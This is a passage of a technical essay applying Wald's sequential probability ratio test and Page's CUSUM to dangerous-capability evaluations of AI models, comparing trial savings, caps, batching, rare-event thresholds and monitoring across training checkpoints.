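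First they recolor every stopping cell to match whichever side is ahead, which does not make the measure worse. Next they replace the rule with the parallel-line rule beyond some very distant toss, which changes the measure by an arbitrarily small amount because few runs get that far. Then they move this cutoff back one toss at a time, adding some stopping cells and erasing others, and show that no step makes the measure worse. When the cutoff reaches zero, the rule is Wald's.

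This proof avoids the continuity arguments and complex analysis of earlier ones, and makes it easy to see what goes wrong with a crooked boundary. But it covers only symmetric coins and only the two sums, so an asymmetric pair like 2% and 10% still requires the 1948 theorem.

### Savings for normally distributed data

The saving is easiest to state for normally distributed observations with equal error rates, where it does not depend on how far apart the hypotheses are. Let the two means differ by $\delta$ standard deviations, let both error rates be $\alpha$, and let $z$ be the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The fixed test needs $4z^2/\delta^2$ observations. Wald's equation, ignoring overshoot, gives $2(1-2\alpha)L/\delta^2$ for the sequential test, where $L = \ln[(1-\alpha)/\alpha]$. The ratio is

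$$\frac{E(N)}{n_{\text{fixed}}} = \frac{(1-2\alpha)\,L}{2z^2}.$$

At error rates of 5% the ratio is 0.49, a saving of 51%. At 1% it is 0.42, a saving of 58%. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, $L$ behaves like $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and $z^2$ like $2\ln(1/\alpha)$, so the ratio tends to a quarter and the saving to 75%. The saving approaches this limit slowly and is still only 69% at error rates of one in a million. As the error rates approach 50%, the ratio tends to $2/\pi$, a saving of 36%.

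Wang (2026) confirms that with symmetric error limits the saving is always between 36% and 75%. The result is for Brownian motion, which moves continuously and so never overshoots the test's thresholds. Evidence from real observations arrives in discrete steps that can overshoot them, so the saving is somewhat smaller.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about the average number of trials, and single runs can be much longer. In the running example, the test is still undecided on about one safe model in seven and one dangerous model in thirty after 127 trials, when the fixed test would have finished. Each further 20 trials settles about 40% of the remaining cases.

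It also assumes that the trials are independent and identically distributed. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020) observe in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* that Wald's limits on the error rates hold for dependent data too, provided that the likelihood ratio is the correct one for the whole sequence. The expected sample sizes and the 1948 theorem do depend on the assumption, because Wald's equation in the form used here needs every trial to move the sum by the same amount on average, and the cost argument needs the future to look the same after every trial.

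The third assumption is that one of the two hypotheses is exactly true. If the true rate is instead near 5%, the sum has no drift and moves at random until it hits a boundary. The average of $S_N^2$ then equals $E(N)$ times the variance of one step. Ignoring overshoot, that average is the product of the distances to the two boundaries, 2.99 × 4.55 = 13.6. The variance is 0.137, so the expected sample size is about 99. The exact figure for a 5% model is about 120, and more than a third of such runs go past 127 trials. In this example, Wald's test still needs no more trials on average than the fixed test, but it saves few.

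With stricter error rates, the sequential test can need more samples on average than the fixed test. For normal data whose true mean is midway between the two hypothesized means, its expected sample size is $L^2/\delta^2$, which compares with the fixed test's sample size as follows.

| Both error rates | Saving when either hypothesis is true | Sample size when the truth is midway |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 27% below the fixed test |
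| 5% | 51% | 20% below |
| 1% | 58% | 2% below |
| 0.1% | 64% | 25% above |
| One in a million | 69% | More than twice the fixed test |

The two columns of results change in opposite directions as the error rates fall, because lower error rates push the boundaries apart. A sum that drifts needs time proportional to the distance, whereas a sum with no drift needs time proportional to the distance squared. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) makes the general point that when the truth differs from both hypotheses, Wald's test can need significantly more observations than a fixed sample with the same error rates.

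This is awkward for safety evaluations, where we want a very low miss rate and borderline models need the most care. But I don't think it makes the test unsuitable, because there are several ways to reduce the problem.

### Capping the number of trials

The simplest remedy is a maximum sample size. Suppose the evaluator stops the running example at 200 trials and treats every undecided model as dangerous. About 1.6% of safe models are still undecided at that point, so the false-alarm rate rises from 2.9% to about 4.5%, still under the 5% limit. This rule can't raise the miss rate.

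Capping the sample size generally reduces the test's power to detect an effect. Pramanik, Johnson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, cite a case in which a fixed-sample test detects an effect 80% of the time and an older truncated version of Wald's test only 74%. Their modification chooses the alternative hypothesis to suit the maximum sample size and sets a separate cutoff for runs still undecided at that size, computed to keep the false-alarm rate at its target. It loses only one or two percentage points of power. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it needs on average about 50% fewer observations than the fixed-sample test if there is no effect and about 20% fewer if there is one.

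Their method uses a formula to choose the alternative hypothesis, and they advise researchers to check that the result is sensible. For a dangerous capability, I think the evaluator should start from the success rate that matters and derive the cap from it.

A cap also changes which boundaries are best, because there is less to gain from continuing as the last permitted trial gets closer. The evaluator finds the best rule by working backwards. At the last permitted trial the evaluator must decide, so the expected loss there is known. One trial earlier, the evaluator compares the expected loss from deciding with $c$ plus the expected loss at the next step, and so on back to the beginning. Novikov (2008), in *Optimal Sequential Procedures with Bayes Decision Rules*, sets this out for a wide class of problems, including ones with dependent observations.

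### Designing for the worst case

Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss proposed a test that minimizes the largest expected sample size over all possible true rates, rather than the expected sample size at the two hypothesized rates, with the same limits on errors. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) shows that its boundaries start further apart than Wald's parallel lines and close in as the sample grows, so stopping early requires stronger evidence than stopping later.

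Exact solutions need a computer. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021) supplies code for success-or-failure data, the kind in the running example, and allows the two error rates to differ.

Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT is an approximation that one can work out by hand. It adds a third success rate between the other two and runs two one-sided tests, each comparing the middle rate with one of the others. If the middle rate in the example is 5%, the evaluator declares danger once the data are at least 20 times ($1/\alpha$) as probable at 5% as at 2%, and safety once they are at least 100 times ($1/\beta$) as probable at 5% as at 10%. By the same argument that gave Wald's boundaries, neither error rate can exceed its target.

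On the plot of successes against trials this gives two lines that meet:

$$k = 3.16 + 0.0328\,n \quad\text{(danger)}, \qquad k = -6.16 + 0.0724\,n \quad\text{(safety)}.$$

The test must end by trial 224, but it takes longer to reach a verdict in clear cases. A model that never succeeds is cleared after 86 failures instead of 54, and the quickest possible danger verdict takes four successes instead of two. These boundaries are cautious, and an evaluator who computed exact error rates could move them closer together.

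Lorden showed that this kind of test nearly minimizes the expected sample size at the middle rate, and Huffman later showed how to choose the middle rate so that the test also nearly solves the original worst-case problem. The gain over Wald's test can be modest. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) compares success rates of 30% and 50% with both error rates at about 5%. Its worst-case procedure averages 45.2 trials at the least favorable rate, compared with 50.8 for Wald's test with boundaries tuned to the same error rates and 56.9 with Wald's approximate boundaries. About half of the improvement over Wald's approximate boundaries therefore comes from correcting for overshoot.

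### Testing in batches

Evaluators often run many attempts in parallel and look at the results together. Clinical researchers do something similar. Pramanik and colleagues give practical reasons for this, including the time needed to collate data from several centers, the difficulty of convening review boards, and outcomes that may not be known for months.

Wald's test adapts easily to sampling in batches. The evaluator computes the likelihood ratio only at the end of each batch and compares it with the same boundaries. The limits on the error rates still hold, because the argument for them uses only the value of the ratio when the test stops. However, the overshoot grows with the size of the batch.

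With batches of 20 in the running example, exact calculation gives an average of about 97 trials for a safe model and 53 for a dangerous one, which is 11 or 12 more than when checking after every attempt. The error rates fall to about 2.1% and 0.6%. The evaluator also checks the data far less often, on average about five times for a safe model and fewer than three for a dangerous one. If setting up a batch takes much more time or money than running another attempt within it, batching is clearly better.

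Under certain conditions, Wald's test is also optimal when observations arrive in batches. Novikov and Popoca Jiménez (2021), in *Optimal Group-Sequential Tests with Groups of Random Size*, let batch sizes be random and define a sampling cost that can include a fixed amount per batch and an amount per observation. If all batch sizes follow the same known distribution and don't depend on the results, the batch version of Wald's test has the lowest average cost under both hypotheses among all batch tests with error rates as low. If the distribution of batch sizes changes from one batch to the next, they characterize the lowest-cost test under only one hypothesis at a time. Only this weaker result would apply to a developer who runs a few quick attempts on early versions of a model and a much larger set before release.

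## Can the test show that one fixed AI model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability?

Wald's test is easiest to apply when the model stays the same throughout the evaluation and evaluators draw its tasks at random from one large pool. The trials are independent and have a constant success rate, as long as repeated runs of one task don't count as separate trials. The test can then show whether the model's success rate on that pool is high or low.

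The test supports a claim about a model's success rate on one set of tasks, which is narrower than a claim that the model has or lacks a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. We can expect about the same score on other questions from that set, but real attackers do not take their tasks from it. A success shows that the system can do at least that much, but a failure is more ambiguous, because a model that can do the task may still fail if evaluators prompt it badly.

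### What to settle before the first trial

The evaluator has to choose the dangerous success rate, and policy documents rarely supply one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that capability thresholds may be fairly abstract, so evaluators use proxy tasks. For example, nobody can test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but evaluators can test whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. The evaluator must decide which exam result counts as dangerous before seeing the data, because someone who already knows that the model succeeded 6 times in 100 can easily find reasons to set the line at 10%.

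Shim's *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) recounts Wald's advice to pick the smallest rate that matters in practice. For an AI system, that rate depends on how a failed attempt affects the attacker. If failed attempts have no consequences and go unnoticed, a model that succeeds 2% of the time is not much safer than one that succeeds 10% of the time, because the attacker needs 114 attempts instead of 22 for a 90% chance of at least one success.

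The safe rate describes the models that the evaluator wants to be able to clear without too much testing. Setting it to zero makes a single success conclusive proof of danger, which is sensible only if the grader never makes mistakes.

Graders make mistakes, so the evaluator should also fix the grading rule in advance. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a grader's verdicts vary randomly, the measured rate describes the model and the grader together. If a grader misses four in ten real successes, a model with a true success rate of 10% appears to have a rate of 6%, and Wald's test clears it about one time in five instead of one time in a hundred.

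### Presuming danger

An evaluator who runs a few trials, sees no success and reports "no evidence of danger" has in effect presumed that the model is safe. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse this presumption. Their null hypothesis, the claim presumed true until the data disprove it, is that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold. The evaluator may call the capability absent only if the results would be very unlikely for a model at that threshold.

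With a threshold of 10% and a miss rate of 1%, the shortest test requires 44 trials without a success, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has only a 0.97% chance of no successes in 44 trials. But a model that succeeds 2% of the time, which the test ought to clear, has a 59% chance of at least one success and would then fail. By exact binomial calculation, a test that allows some successes needs more trials but fails fewer of these models.

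| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 2% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 41% |
| 1 | 64 | 63% |
| 2 | 81 | 78% |
| 3 | 97 | 87% |
| 4 | 113 | 92% |
| 5 | 127 | 96% |

The evaluator has to choose a row in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose model fails the first row might run 20 more trials and try the second, then the third, and so on down the table. Each row has a miss rate of at most 1%, but a 10% model that can try every row passes at least one of them 2.9% of the time. This is the same repeated-looks problem, but here the extra looks produce false reassurance.

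Wald's test avoids this problem because its lower boundary allows for checking the results after every trial, and it never clears a model just for lack of evidence. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a sequential version of their test from it. In their abstract, they report up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The reduction is similar in the running example, about a third for a safe model.

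They also applied their methods to published evaluation data and concluded that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The abstract does not name the evaluations. As an illustration, a model that succeeds on 10% of trials would fail 20 times in a row 12% of the time. An evaluator who saw 20 failures and wanted a 1% miss rate could rule out only success rates above about 21%.

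Developers usually test for several capabilities at once, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections for this. One of them, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Whether an evaluator needs it depends on the claim. If a developer releases a model only after it passes all ten of its tests, no correction is needed, because a model with one of the dangerous capabilities would pass the test for it at most 1% of the time. A developer who publishes ten separate clearances and wants to be 99% sure that all of them are right needs a miss rate of 0.1% for each, which takes 66 clean trials per capability instead of 44. False alarms accumulate in either case. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, a model with none of the ten capabilities triggers at least one alarm up to 40% of the time.

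Simes's correction is less strict than Bonferroni's. It ranks the ten results by strength and applies looser limits to the weaker ones. In its basic form, however, it would show only that the model lacks at least one of the ten capabilities, so the model could still have the other nine.

### The price of rare events

For some harms, a 2% success rate would be far too high. Suppose the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000 and the safe rate is 1 in 10,000, with the same error rates as before. Each failure then lowers the running sum of log-likelihood ratios by 0.0009, so the evaluator needs 5,058 trials without a success to reach the lower boundary.

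The weight of a success depends on the ratio of the two rates, while the weight of a failure depends roughly on the difference between them. If both rates are divided by ten, a success is as informative as before, but a failure is only about a tenth as informative.

| Safe rate | Dangerous rate | Fewest trials for a safety verdict | Two successes prove danger if the second comes by trial |
|---|---|---|---|
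| 2% | 10% | 54 | 4 |
| 0.2% | 1% | 566 | 30 |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 5,689 | 293 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 5,058 | 1,800 |

Two successes can be enough to establish danger at any of these scales, though they take longer to appear when they are rare. Evidence of safety comes almost entirely from failures, and the test needs more of them as the rates fall. In the last row, a single success cancels about 2,557 failures. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 trials has a 40% chance of at least one success in the first 5,058, so clearing it takes about 6,200 trials on average (ignoring overshoot). A fixed-sample test would need roughly 10,000.

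Evidence that a capability is present can also be gathered more efficiently. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Ordinary sampling often finds no harmful answer, and the lower bound on the probability is then zero. They instead steer the model towards harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to the ones they find. The total can't exceed the true probability, so it is a valid lower bound even if the steering is crude. The method can't support a claim that a capability is absent, because finding few harmful answers might only mean that the search was poor.

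An evaluator of rare events needs a method built for rates near zero, because general-purpose guarantees can require far more trials. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stopping rule that doesn't require the evaluator to specify a safe rate. The evaluator keeps a margin of error around the observed rate that holds at every trial simultaneously, and stops when the whole interval lies on one side of a limit. With a limit of 10% and a 1% chance of error, the paper's formula requires 378 clean trials, compared with 44 for the fixed rule above. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, it requires about 4.2 million, compared with 4,603. The margin is valid for any success rate, including 50%, where results vary most, so the number of trials required rises roughly with the square of one over the limit.

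Certifying a model whose true rate is just under the threshold takes many trials under any method. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives a minimum for the average number of trials any sequential test needs to certify that a rate is below a threshold. For a threshold of 10% and a 1% chance of error in either direction, the minimum is 88 trials if the true rate is 2%, 270 if it is 5% and about 1,900 if it is 8%. This fits the advice of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, that confidence in an argument from inability should decrease as evaluation results approach the danger threshold. An evaluator with only a few hundred trials can't certify an 8% model as under 10% at these error rates, and should report that limit.

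### When the dangerous rate is not one number

No evaluator believes that dangerous models succeed exactly 10% of the time. The danger hypothesis really covers every rate from 10% upwards. One way to handle this is to average the likelihood ratio over those rates, with weights $\pi(\theta)$ that add up to one:

$$\bar\Lambda_n = \int_{0.1}^{1} \frac{\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}}{0.02^{k}\;0.98^{\,n-k}}\;\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

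Statisticians call this a mixture likelihood ratio, and Shim notes that it is mathematically a Bayes factor. The argument for Wald's upper boundary still applies when the weighted average replaces the single rate, so the average for a 2% model exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time.

If the evaluator puts half the weight on 10% and half on 50%, the average is at least half of either ratio, so the evaluator loses at most a factor of two, or 0.69 on the logarithmic scale. For a true rate of 10%, this adds about eight trials. For a model with a true rate of 50%, mixing saves less than one trial on average, because Wald's test aimed at 10% already flags such a model within about five trials. In the running example, mixing is therefore not worthwhile for raising alarms.

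Averaging over the dangerous rates can clear a dangerous model too easily. If the evaluator spreads the weight evenly from 10% to 100% and applies Wald's lower boundary to the average likelihood ratio, 19 clean trials bring it below the boundary of 0.0105. This happens because high rates carry most of the weight, and clean trials quickly make those rates almost impossible. But a model with a 10% rate produces 19 clean trials 13.5% of the time. The miss rate is therefore about 1% averaged over all the dangerous rates, but more than 13% at the 10% rate, which is the hardest to detect.

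Many mixture tests cannot show that a model is safe. Shim explains that they stop only when the evidence against the null hypothesis is strong enough or the evaluator reaches a maximum sample size. If the weights also cover rates just above 2%, such a test will flag a model with a rate of 2.1%, given enough trials.

The other common approach is the generalized likelihood ratio, whose numerator uses the dangerous rate that best fits the data. It works well for clearing models. If the best-fitting dangerous rate makes the data less than $B$ times as probable as the safe rate does, then so does every other dangerous rate, and the miss rate is controlled at all of them. When the observed success rate is below 10%, the best-fitting dangerous rate is 10%, so the rule for clearing a model is the same as Wald's.

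Using the best-fitting rate makes the test raise alarms too readily, because the hypothesis is chosen after the data are in. If the first trial is a success, the best-fitting rate is 100% and the ratio is 50, which crosses the boundary. With the boundary left at 19.8, the false-alarm rate rises from 2.9% to about 5.2%, just over the limit. The evaluator would have to raise the boundary, and would gain little from doing so. Together, these calculations support Wald's original advice for a one-sided question like this one, which is to test at the smallest rate that matters.

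That advice fails if the safe rate is also unknown, as when evaluators ask whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one that people already trust. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a problem of this form in robotics. The method compares the success rates of two control programs when neither rate is known, and limits the false-positive rate for every pair of rates in which the new program is no better. It used up to 40% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. If the evidence is still weak when the planned trials run out, the method abstains, a third verdict that would also be useful to AI evaluators.

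### Early stopping in practice

Several recent tools stop evaluations of language models early, but most of them estimate a success rate instead of testing whether it is above or below a threshold. Pilditch (2026) draws this distinction in *Knowing When to Stop*. His package, optstop, from the UK AI Security Institute, stops an evaluation when the credible interval for the success rate is narrow enough. This interval contains the rate with a stated probability, given the data and a prior. The default probability is 97%, and his experiments stopped at a width of five percentage points.

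He tried it in nine settings, crossing three types of score with low, middling and high performance. In each setting he ran all of the roughly 2,000 trials, ten on each of about 200 test items, and recorded where the package would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, or 81% on average, and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. These savings are relative to a large number of trials, and 19% of 2,000 is still 380, about three times the fixed sample in the running example.

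Dangerous capabilities often have success rates near zero, where this approach is weakest. In a simulation with a nominal success rate of 1% (0.65% in the generated data), the rule without a safeguard stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the rate in the data. Pilditch's safeguard multiplies the interval's width by five when performance is low. With it, the evaluation ran for 910 trials and gave an estimate of 0.8%. The safeguard applied to estimates below 10% in this simulation, but the package's default threshold is 1%, so the default might not have prevented the early stop at 2.7%.

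The intervals have no known miss rate either. In another of his simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value about 80% of the time. Someone who clears a model because its interval ends below 10% doesn't know how often that procedure would clear a model whose true rate is 10%.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*. They analyze results in batches of 100 examples and use Pocock's method, which applies the same stricter significance level each time the results are checked. In existing records of 206 models that process images and text, they found that stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points reduced the number of examples by 80%. This is still estimation, but they also include a rule that stops when a model's score is confidently above or below a threshold, which is a hypothesis test.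 Discarding models that scored below 60 points and estimating the rest to within two points took 30% of the full number of examples, compared with 50% without the threshold.

Their method assumes independent observations, a number of looks fixed in advance, and an approximately normal test statistic. The normal approximation is reasonable for a score near 60 but poor for a dangerous task at which the model rarely succeeds. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will have no successes in 13% of batches of 100 attempts, and the variance estimated from such a batch is zero, which would make the score look certain. At rates this low, Wald's test is better because it uses exact binomial probabilities.

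Kher and colleagues save trials in another way, by sending each new trial to the prompt whose result is most uncertain. They estimate how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above a chosen level. On two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, this took 43 to 44% fewer trials than spreading them evenly. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, it saved almost none, because the model treated nearly all the prompts alike. A safe model would also fail nearly every trial of a dangerous task, so this method is unlikely to save many trials for an evaluator trying to show that the model is safe.

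## Can evaluations of successive training checkpoints form one test?

Wald's test assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true from the first trial to the last. Training breaks this assumption because it changes the model. A model that succeeds at the mock break-in 2% of the time at one checkpoint may succeed 10% of the time a few checkpoints later, and then neither hypothesis describes the whole sequence of trials. The evaluator now has to ask whether the success rate has risen yet, rather than which hypothesis is true.

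To compare the designs, suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints. The success rate is 2% at the first six and 10% at the last four.

### A new test at each checkpoint

The simplest design is to run a separate Wald test on each checkpoint. The model doesn't change within a checkpoint, so everything said so far about a fixed model applies.

The drawback is that false alarms accumulate over ten checkpoints, as they do over ten capabilities. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 40%. At the 2.9% rate that Wald's test actually has, the chance is about 25%, which is still a high chance of needlessly interrupting the training of a safe model.

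The evaluator can fix this by limiting each test's false-alarm rate to 0.5%. The upper boundary rises from 19.8 to 198, and the average number of trials needed to flag a dangerous checkpoint rises from 42 to about 69. Clearing a safe checkpoint takes only about eight more trials than before. Misses matter less than in a single test, because a model that stays dangerous is tested again at every later checkpoint.

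This design works only if every checkpoint gets enough trials for a verdict. Suppose the evaluator can run only 20 trials at each one. Even 20 failures in a row are too few to declare safety, which takes at least 54. With the 0.5% rate, a checkpoint that succeeds 10% of the time triggers an alarm within 20 trials only about 9% of the time, and with the original 5% rate, only about 33%. When a checkpoint ends without a verdict, the evaluator discards its evidence and starts over at the next one.

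### One pooled test

If the evaluator kept that evidence and ran a single likelihood ratio through all ten checkpoints, Wald's lower boundary would end the test almost at once. A model that fails its first 54 trials gets a safety verdict, probably at the first checkpoint, and the evaluator never tests the other nine.

The evaluator could ignore the lower boundary and keep sampling. If early checkpoints failed 200 times in a row, the sum of log-likelihood ratios would be −17. A newly dangerous model raises the sum by 0.084 per trial on average, so it would need about 237 more trials to reach the upper boundary at 2.99, whereas a fresh test would need about 35. In the ten-checkpoint example, with 100 trials at each, the sum is near −31 after the sixth checkpoint, and the model needs about 400 more trials, which is all the remaining four checkpoints provide.

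The delay has no upper limit. The longer the model has been safe, the longer the pooled test takes to detect that it no longer is, because failures by old versions count as evidence that the new one is safe. Early checkpoints make this worse, since they may fail for reasons that later disappear. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on practice among the large AI developers that belong to it, notes that a benchmark might not be informative about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. For example, two hundred failures by a model that can't yet follow instructions are very weak evidence about the finished model.

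### A sum that restarts at zero

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy for a similar problem in factories, where a production process runs well for a long time and then starts turning out bad items. His method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps the running sum of log-likelihood ratios but resets it to zero whenever it would fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + z_n), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

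Here $z_n$ is the same step as in Wald's test, 1.61 or −0.085. The evaluator raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. One can think of the procedure as a chain of Wald tests with the lower boundary at zero, where reaching it starts the next test instead of producing a safety verdict. However long the model has been safe, the sum can't fall below zero, so it never has to climb back from a negative value when the model becomes dangerous.

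The sum $W_n$ also equals the largest log-likelihood ratio over all stretches of trials that end with the latest one. With a threshold of log 1,000, or 6.9, the alarm therefore sounds when the evaluator sees five successes within any 18 consecutive trials, six within 38, seven within 58, and so on, with 20 more trials for each further success.

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows that a threshold of $\log(1/\alpha)$ guarantees an average of at least $1/\alpha$ trials before a false alarm, and that the average delay in detecting a change is roughly the threshold divided by the average rise per trial after the change. A threshold of log 1,000 therefore gives an average of at least 1,000 trials before a false alarm and, with an average rise of 0.0843 per trial, a delay of about 6.91/0.0843, or 82 trials.

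The second figure is fairly accurate. Overshoot adds about 7 trials, and resetting the sum to zero saves about 11, so the delay is closer to 78. The first figure is very loose. An approximation that allows for overshoot and for the many trials a safe model's sum spends at zero gives about 34,000 trials between false alarms. An evaluator who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 trials could cut the delay to about 37 trials by lowering the threshold to about log 32. But a ten-checkpoint run of 1,000 trials on a safe model would then produce a false alarm more often than not.

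The table compares the designs on the ten-checkpoint example. The new tests run until they reach a decision, and the other two designs use 100 trials per checkpoint. The figures are approximate and assume independent trials, although neighboring checkpoints probably succeed on many of the same tasks.

| Design | Chance of a false alarm if the model stays safe | Average trials to an alarm once the model is dangerous |
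|---|---|---|
| New Wald test each time, 5% rate | 25% | 42 |
| New Wald test each time, 0.5% rate | 3% | 69 |
| One pooled test, lower boundary ignored | 3% | 400 |
| CUSUM, threshold log 1,000 | 3% | 78 |

At the same false-alarm rate, a new test at each checkpoint is slightly quicker than CUSUM because the evaluator knows that the model can change only between checkpoints and starts each test at the right moment, whereas CUSUM allows for a change at any trial. But CUSUM is better when each checkpoint gets few trials. With 20 trials per checkpoint, CUSUM takes about four checkpoints on average to detect the dangerous model. The strict new test, which detects it 9% of the time at each attempt, takes about eleven.

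CUSUM cannot show that a model is safe, however. The sum starts at zero and stays there if the first trial is a failure, so a value of zero only means that no recent stretch of trials favors danger. To declare the final model safe, a developer still needs a separate test of that model.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

A method for detecting a change has to trade false alarms against delay, and the delay depends on when the change happens and what the data looked like beforehand. No procedure minimizes the delay for every possible change point at once, so the theory needs a way to reduce all these delays to one number. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, credit Gary Lorden with the first worst-case theory, published in 1971. Write $T$ for the trial at which the alarm sounds and $\nu$ for the last trial before the change. Lorden's measure is

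$$\sup_{\nu}\; \operatorname{ess\,sup}\; E_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_\nu\big],$$

which is the average delay given the results before the change, maximized over those results and over the time of the change. The aim is to make this number as small as possible among procedures that average at least $\gamma$ trials before a false alarm.

CUSUM's average delay is longest when the change comes while the sum is at zero, its lowest possible value. The sum starts at zero, so the figure of 78 trials above is the worst-case average. Lorden's measure is infinite for the pooled test.

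Lorden's argument for the false-alarm guarantee uses a one-sided version of Wald's test, which declares danger when the likelihood ratio reaches 1,000 and never declares safety. For a safe model, the chance that this test ever raises an alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. Starting a new copy of the test at every trial, and stopping when any copy raises an alarm, is the same as running CUSUM. Since each copy has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, the average wait for the first false alarm is at least 1,000 trials.

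Lorden showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest possible delay tends to one as the required time between false alarms grows. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, the proof that no procedure can do much better relies on the 1948 theorem that Wald's test is exactly optimal. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) states this result formally and relies on Ya'acov Ritov's 1990 alternative proof.

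Lorden's measure can look too pessimistic, because it supposes that the change comes at the worst moment given the results so far. In Moustakides's later interpretation, which Veeravalli and Banerjee summarize, it is the right measure if an adversary who sees the observations chooses when the change happens. If the adversary sees only the procedure's average performance, a milder measure due to Moshe Pollak applies. A developer isn't an adversary, but a developer who adjusts training in response to evaluation results lets those results influence when the model changes, which is a fair reason to prefer Lorden's stricter measure.

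The exact result relies on the strong assumptions that the observations are independent, the change is sudden, and the evaluator knows the distributions before and after it. An evaluator who doesn't know the rate after the change can estimate it from the data or average over possible rates, much as in a mixture test. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that both methods do asymptotically as well as if the evaluator had known the rate, but neither has a simple recursion like Page's, so the evaluator has to keep the past data or a long window of it.

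*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) allows uncertainty about the distributions both before and after the change. It uses an ordinary CUSUM built from the least favorable pair of distributions, which under its conditions increases the worst-case delay by at most a fixed factor. In the running example, that pair is 2% and 10%, provided every safe model succeeds at most 2% of the time and every dangerous one at least 10%. An early checkpoint that never succeeds then causes no problem, and a model that jumps to 50% triggers the alarm sooner than one at 10%.

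### Gradual growth

The assumption of a sudden change is harder to relax. A model may gain an ability gradually, and it then passes through rates that match neither the safe hypothesis nor the dangerous one.

A success rate near 5% is as hard for CUSUM as for Wald's test, because the sum has almost no drift there. If the rate jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there, CUSUM takes about 400 trials on average to raise an alarm instead of 78. A CUSUM designed for a rise from 2% to 5% is also slow, because the formula gives a delay of about 424 trials at the same threshold.

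Now suppose the rate climbs steadily from 2% to 10% over 1,000 trials. The sum stays close to zero until about trial 380, when the rate passes 5%. It then rises, slowly at first and then faster, and its expected value reaches the threshold about 320 trials later, when the success rate is about 7.6%. Random fluctuations will usually trigger the alarm somewhat earlier. The evaluator gets a warning before the rate reaches 10%, but someone who considered 5% unacceptable would by then have trained a model past that level without knowing it.

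Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, approach the same difficulty from another direction. In their model, an AI system's level of danger is a single number $y_t$ that tends to rise over time. Evaluators have tests for different levels of danger, and a sensitivity function $r(y)$ describes how well the tests cover each level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. The probability that they have noticed the crossing of a threshold $y^*$ is

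$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

At the moment of crossing, this probability is zero because the integral covers no distance yet. If the sensitivity is constant at $r$, the probability reaches one half only when the system is $0.69/r$ past the threshold. Better tests shorten the lag, but no finite sensitivity removes it. The model has no false alarms because it assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level. It also relies on simulations rather than data from real evaluations. The paper suggests balancing investment between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers, which limits the lag if abilities grow faster than expected.

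The same lag affects a threshold on the success rate. A developer can allow for it by setting the danger hypothesis below the rate they fear, so that the alarm sounds while there is still some margin. This leads to more false alarms on harmless models or requires more trials.

### How long a safety verdict lasts

When Wald's test clears a checkpoint, the result applies only to that checkpoint. Further training can make the model dangerous, and the test's 1% miss rate does not include that risk.

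The old evidence still has some value. Albert Shiryaev's version of change detection, which Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe, assumes that the change has a constant probability of happening at each step. For checkpoints, each step is a round of training. If the evaluator started at odds of 1 to 9 that the model was dangerous and has just cleared it, the probability of danger is about 1 in 860. If the next round of training has a 2% chance of making the model dangerous, the probability at the next checkpoint is about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the new training. Even 10,000 clean trials on the old checkpoint would not have brought that probability below 2%.

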